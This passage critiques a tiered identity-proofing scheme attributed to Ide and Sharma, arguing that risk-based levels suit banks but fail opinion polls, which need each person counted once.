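Ide and Sharma propose stronger proof for more sensitive services: a phone or email check at the lowest level, then a physical ID, then biometrics, then several proofs together. This works for a bank, where the danger grows with how much a thief could take from the account holder. An opinion poll would be at the lowest level, because people lose little if a stranger answers in their name, but polls are among the services that most need to count each person once.
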